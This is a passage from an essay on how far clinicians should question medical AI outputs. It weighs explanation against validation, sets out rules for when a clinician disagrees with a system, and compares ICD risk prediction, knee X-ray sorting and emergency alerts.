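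On this view, the hospital would question a system in every way it allows before adopting it, and clinicians would only need to inspect its inputs, its limits and the hospital's findings. That is a sensible division of labour, but a hospital can explain a system without knowing anything about a particular output. Even an excellent audit won't reveal that this man's record contains an old LVEF. Hospitals also fail, as when they kept using Epic's first sepsis model for years after the Michigan results. Clinicians therefore need to see the evidence as well as the hospital's assurance.

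Theunissen and Browning also underestimate what readable models can do. They doubt that such a model would have helped the doctors in the pneumonia project, because no single factor represented the extra care that patients with asthma received, but the researchers discovered the problem by reading a rule. *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* recommends combining thorough validation in real clinics with explanations that are incomplete but practical enough to help a doctor and patient decide.

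### When the clinician and the system disagree

The practical consequences of these positions are clearest when clinician and system disagree, because a clinician who agrees with an output would usually have done the same without it. Pozzi and colleagues invent a case in which a 75-year-old comes to an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small clot in a lung artery. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has previously bled from the gut. A well-tested system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced physician, would give none and watch the patient closely. The patient is worried about bleeding, and the guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

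The doctor could defer to the system. Bjerring and Busch think that a doctor who cares only about getting the answer right should accept the answer of a more accurate system, although they worry about the effect on patient-centred care. Grote and Berens (2020) think deferring is reasonable even when the doctor and the system are about equally confident, because the system has probably learned from several experts.

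For yes-or-no questions, arithmetic supports deferring to a very accurate system. If a doctor errs 12% of the time and a system 3%, independently of each other, the doctor is right in only about 18% of their disagreements. If the system instead errs 13% of the time, like the Copenhagen knee tool, the doctor is right in about 52%, so there is little reason to prefer either one.

These odds no longer apply if the doctor has important information that the system lacks. Pozzi and colleagues explain that PE-TER compared the patient with stable and otherwise healthy people, but someone with kidney disease and a history of bleeding isn't otherwise healthy. If the system's inputs left out those conditions, Dr Parker has a good reason to discount its advice.

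She could also override the system. Many guidelines require that doctors be free to do this, but Pozzi and colleagues object that the guidelines don't specify when it is appropriate. They mention an accident at Alton Towers, a British amusement park, where five people suffered serious injuries on a roller coaster after someone overrode its computerised safety system. Overriding is easier to justify when the doctor can name a fact the system missed than when she only feels unusually confident.

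Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose a rule that another doctor must give an opinion whenever an AI diagnosis contradicts the first doctor's. Doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility as equals, which Kempt and Nagel think a doctor and an AI system can't do. Pozzi and colleagues reply that there may not be time for this when a patient has a clot, and that the second doctor might suggest a third treatment. The rule also doesn't help when the doctor and the system agree on a wrong answer. Still, it makes sense when there is time and the odds are close to even, as with the knee tool, because that is when another opinion adds most.

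Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard procedure and suggest looking at what the doctor and the system disagree about. If the system lacks evidence that the doctor has, inspecting its inputs should reveal this. If both have the same evidence but weigh it differently, she could change an input to see how much the output changes. If the disagreement is over whether a clot or a bleed is the worse risk, she should ask the patient, because questioning the system can't settle that.

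They also suggest a compromise in which Dr Parker gives a short course of blood thinners. That may be right, but a treatment isn't safer just because it lies between two others. She would need evidence that a short course suits patients like this one.

### Three situations compared

How much a clinician must question an AI's reasoning depends on how much time she has, whether anyone can check the output, and whose values are at stake.

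| | ICD recommendation | Sorting knee X-rays | Emergency alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for questions | Days or weeks | Minutes, with a later reading | Very little |
| Can anyone check the output? | Not on the day | Yes, by reading the X-ray | Partly, by examining the patient |
| Explanation View | Requires an explanation, because doctor and patient decide together | On Holm's version, may not require one | Requires one that staff may have no time to read |
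| Validation View | Requires evidence that the 1% doesn't have | Accepts the tool if its local error rate is low enough | Accepts the alert if it has proved safe and reliable |
| Institutional explanation | Covers the model but not this man's record | Covers most of what staff need | Covers most of what staff need, if they learn it beforehand |
| If clinician and system disagree | Find the source, ask the patient and perhaps a colleague | Ask a second reader | Follow a rule agreed beforehand |

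For the man with the 1% risk, both of Holm's views lead to the same answer. Nobody has shown that the model works, and an explanation of a model that predicts little better than chance wouldn't give the cardiologist a reason to use it. A better model would make the choice harder. Suppose a large trial found that patients whose doctors followed the model lived as long as other patients and needed fewer ICDs. If that model put this man's risk at 1%, the cardiologist could reasonably give the figure a lot of weight without knowing how the model produced it. She would still have to inspect the inputs, and with weeks to decide, she should also change a few values, if the screen allows it, to see how the estimate changes. These checks take minutes, and a mistake could kill him.

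If a language model recommends waiting rather than operating, the clinician needs to ask more, because the recommendation includes a judgement about how much risk justifies an operation. She should rerun it with the facts that matter most to the patient and see whether the advice changes. If she still can't tell what that judgement was, she can check the facts the model cites and decide with the patient whether the risk justifies an operation.

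Sorting knee X-rays requires much less. Anyone with the right training can check the output by reading the image, which is more reliable than judging an explanation. Holm's argument from shared decisions hardly applies to deciding who has an MRI scan first, though it will apply when the patient chooses a treatment. The hospital must know the tool's error rate and have decided what rate it will accept. The radiographer must check that the image is clear and shows the correct knee. Someone should also read the X-ray independently before anyone tells a patient they have osteoarthritis. If nobody nearby can read the image, the staff depend on the tool almost as much as the cardiologist depends on a forecast, and they should treat the result as provisional.

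In an emergency, questioning an AI's reasoning can do more harm than good because it takes time. Lim and colleagues accept that critical engagement may be less valuable there. They cite a study of children in cardiac arrest in which each extra minute before the ambulance arrived lowered the odds of surviving to leave hospital by 12%. At that rate, a five-minute delay would cut the odds by almost half. Most emergencies are less extreme, but a doctor who stops to study a SHAP display during one still risks the patient's life.

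The hospital therefore has to question an alert system before anyone needs it. It should find out how often the alerts are false, whether they depend on doctors' suspicions, as Epic's sepsis alerts did, and whether patients do better when staff respond. It should also decide what staff will do when they have no time to think. An alert can be reason enough to go to the bedside, which is nearly harmless. But an unexplained alert should never be the only reason to give a drug that dissolves clots, because these drugs can cause fatal bleeding.

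Some emergency clinicians still want reasons. One, in a study that Lim and colleagues cite, said they would want to know why a system had made a diagnosis so that they could decide whether to investigate further. One line on the screen could be enough if it names something staff can check, such as a sudden fall in blood pressure. A nurse can then measure the blood pressure again and find out within a minute if the cuff had slipped, without having to judge whether the model gave the reading the right weight.
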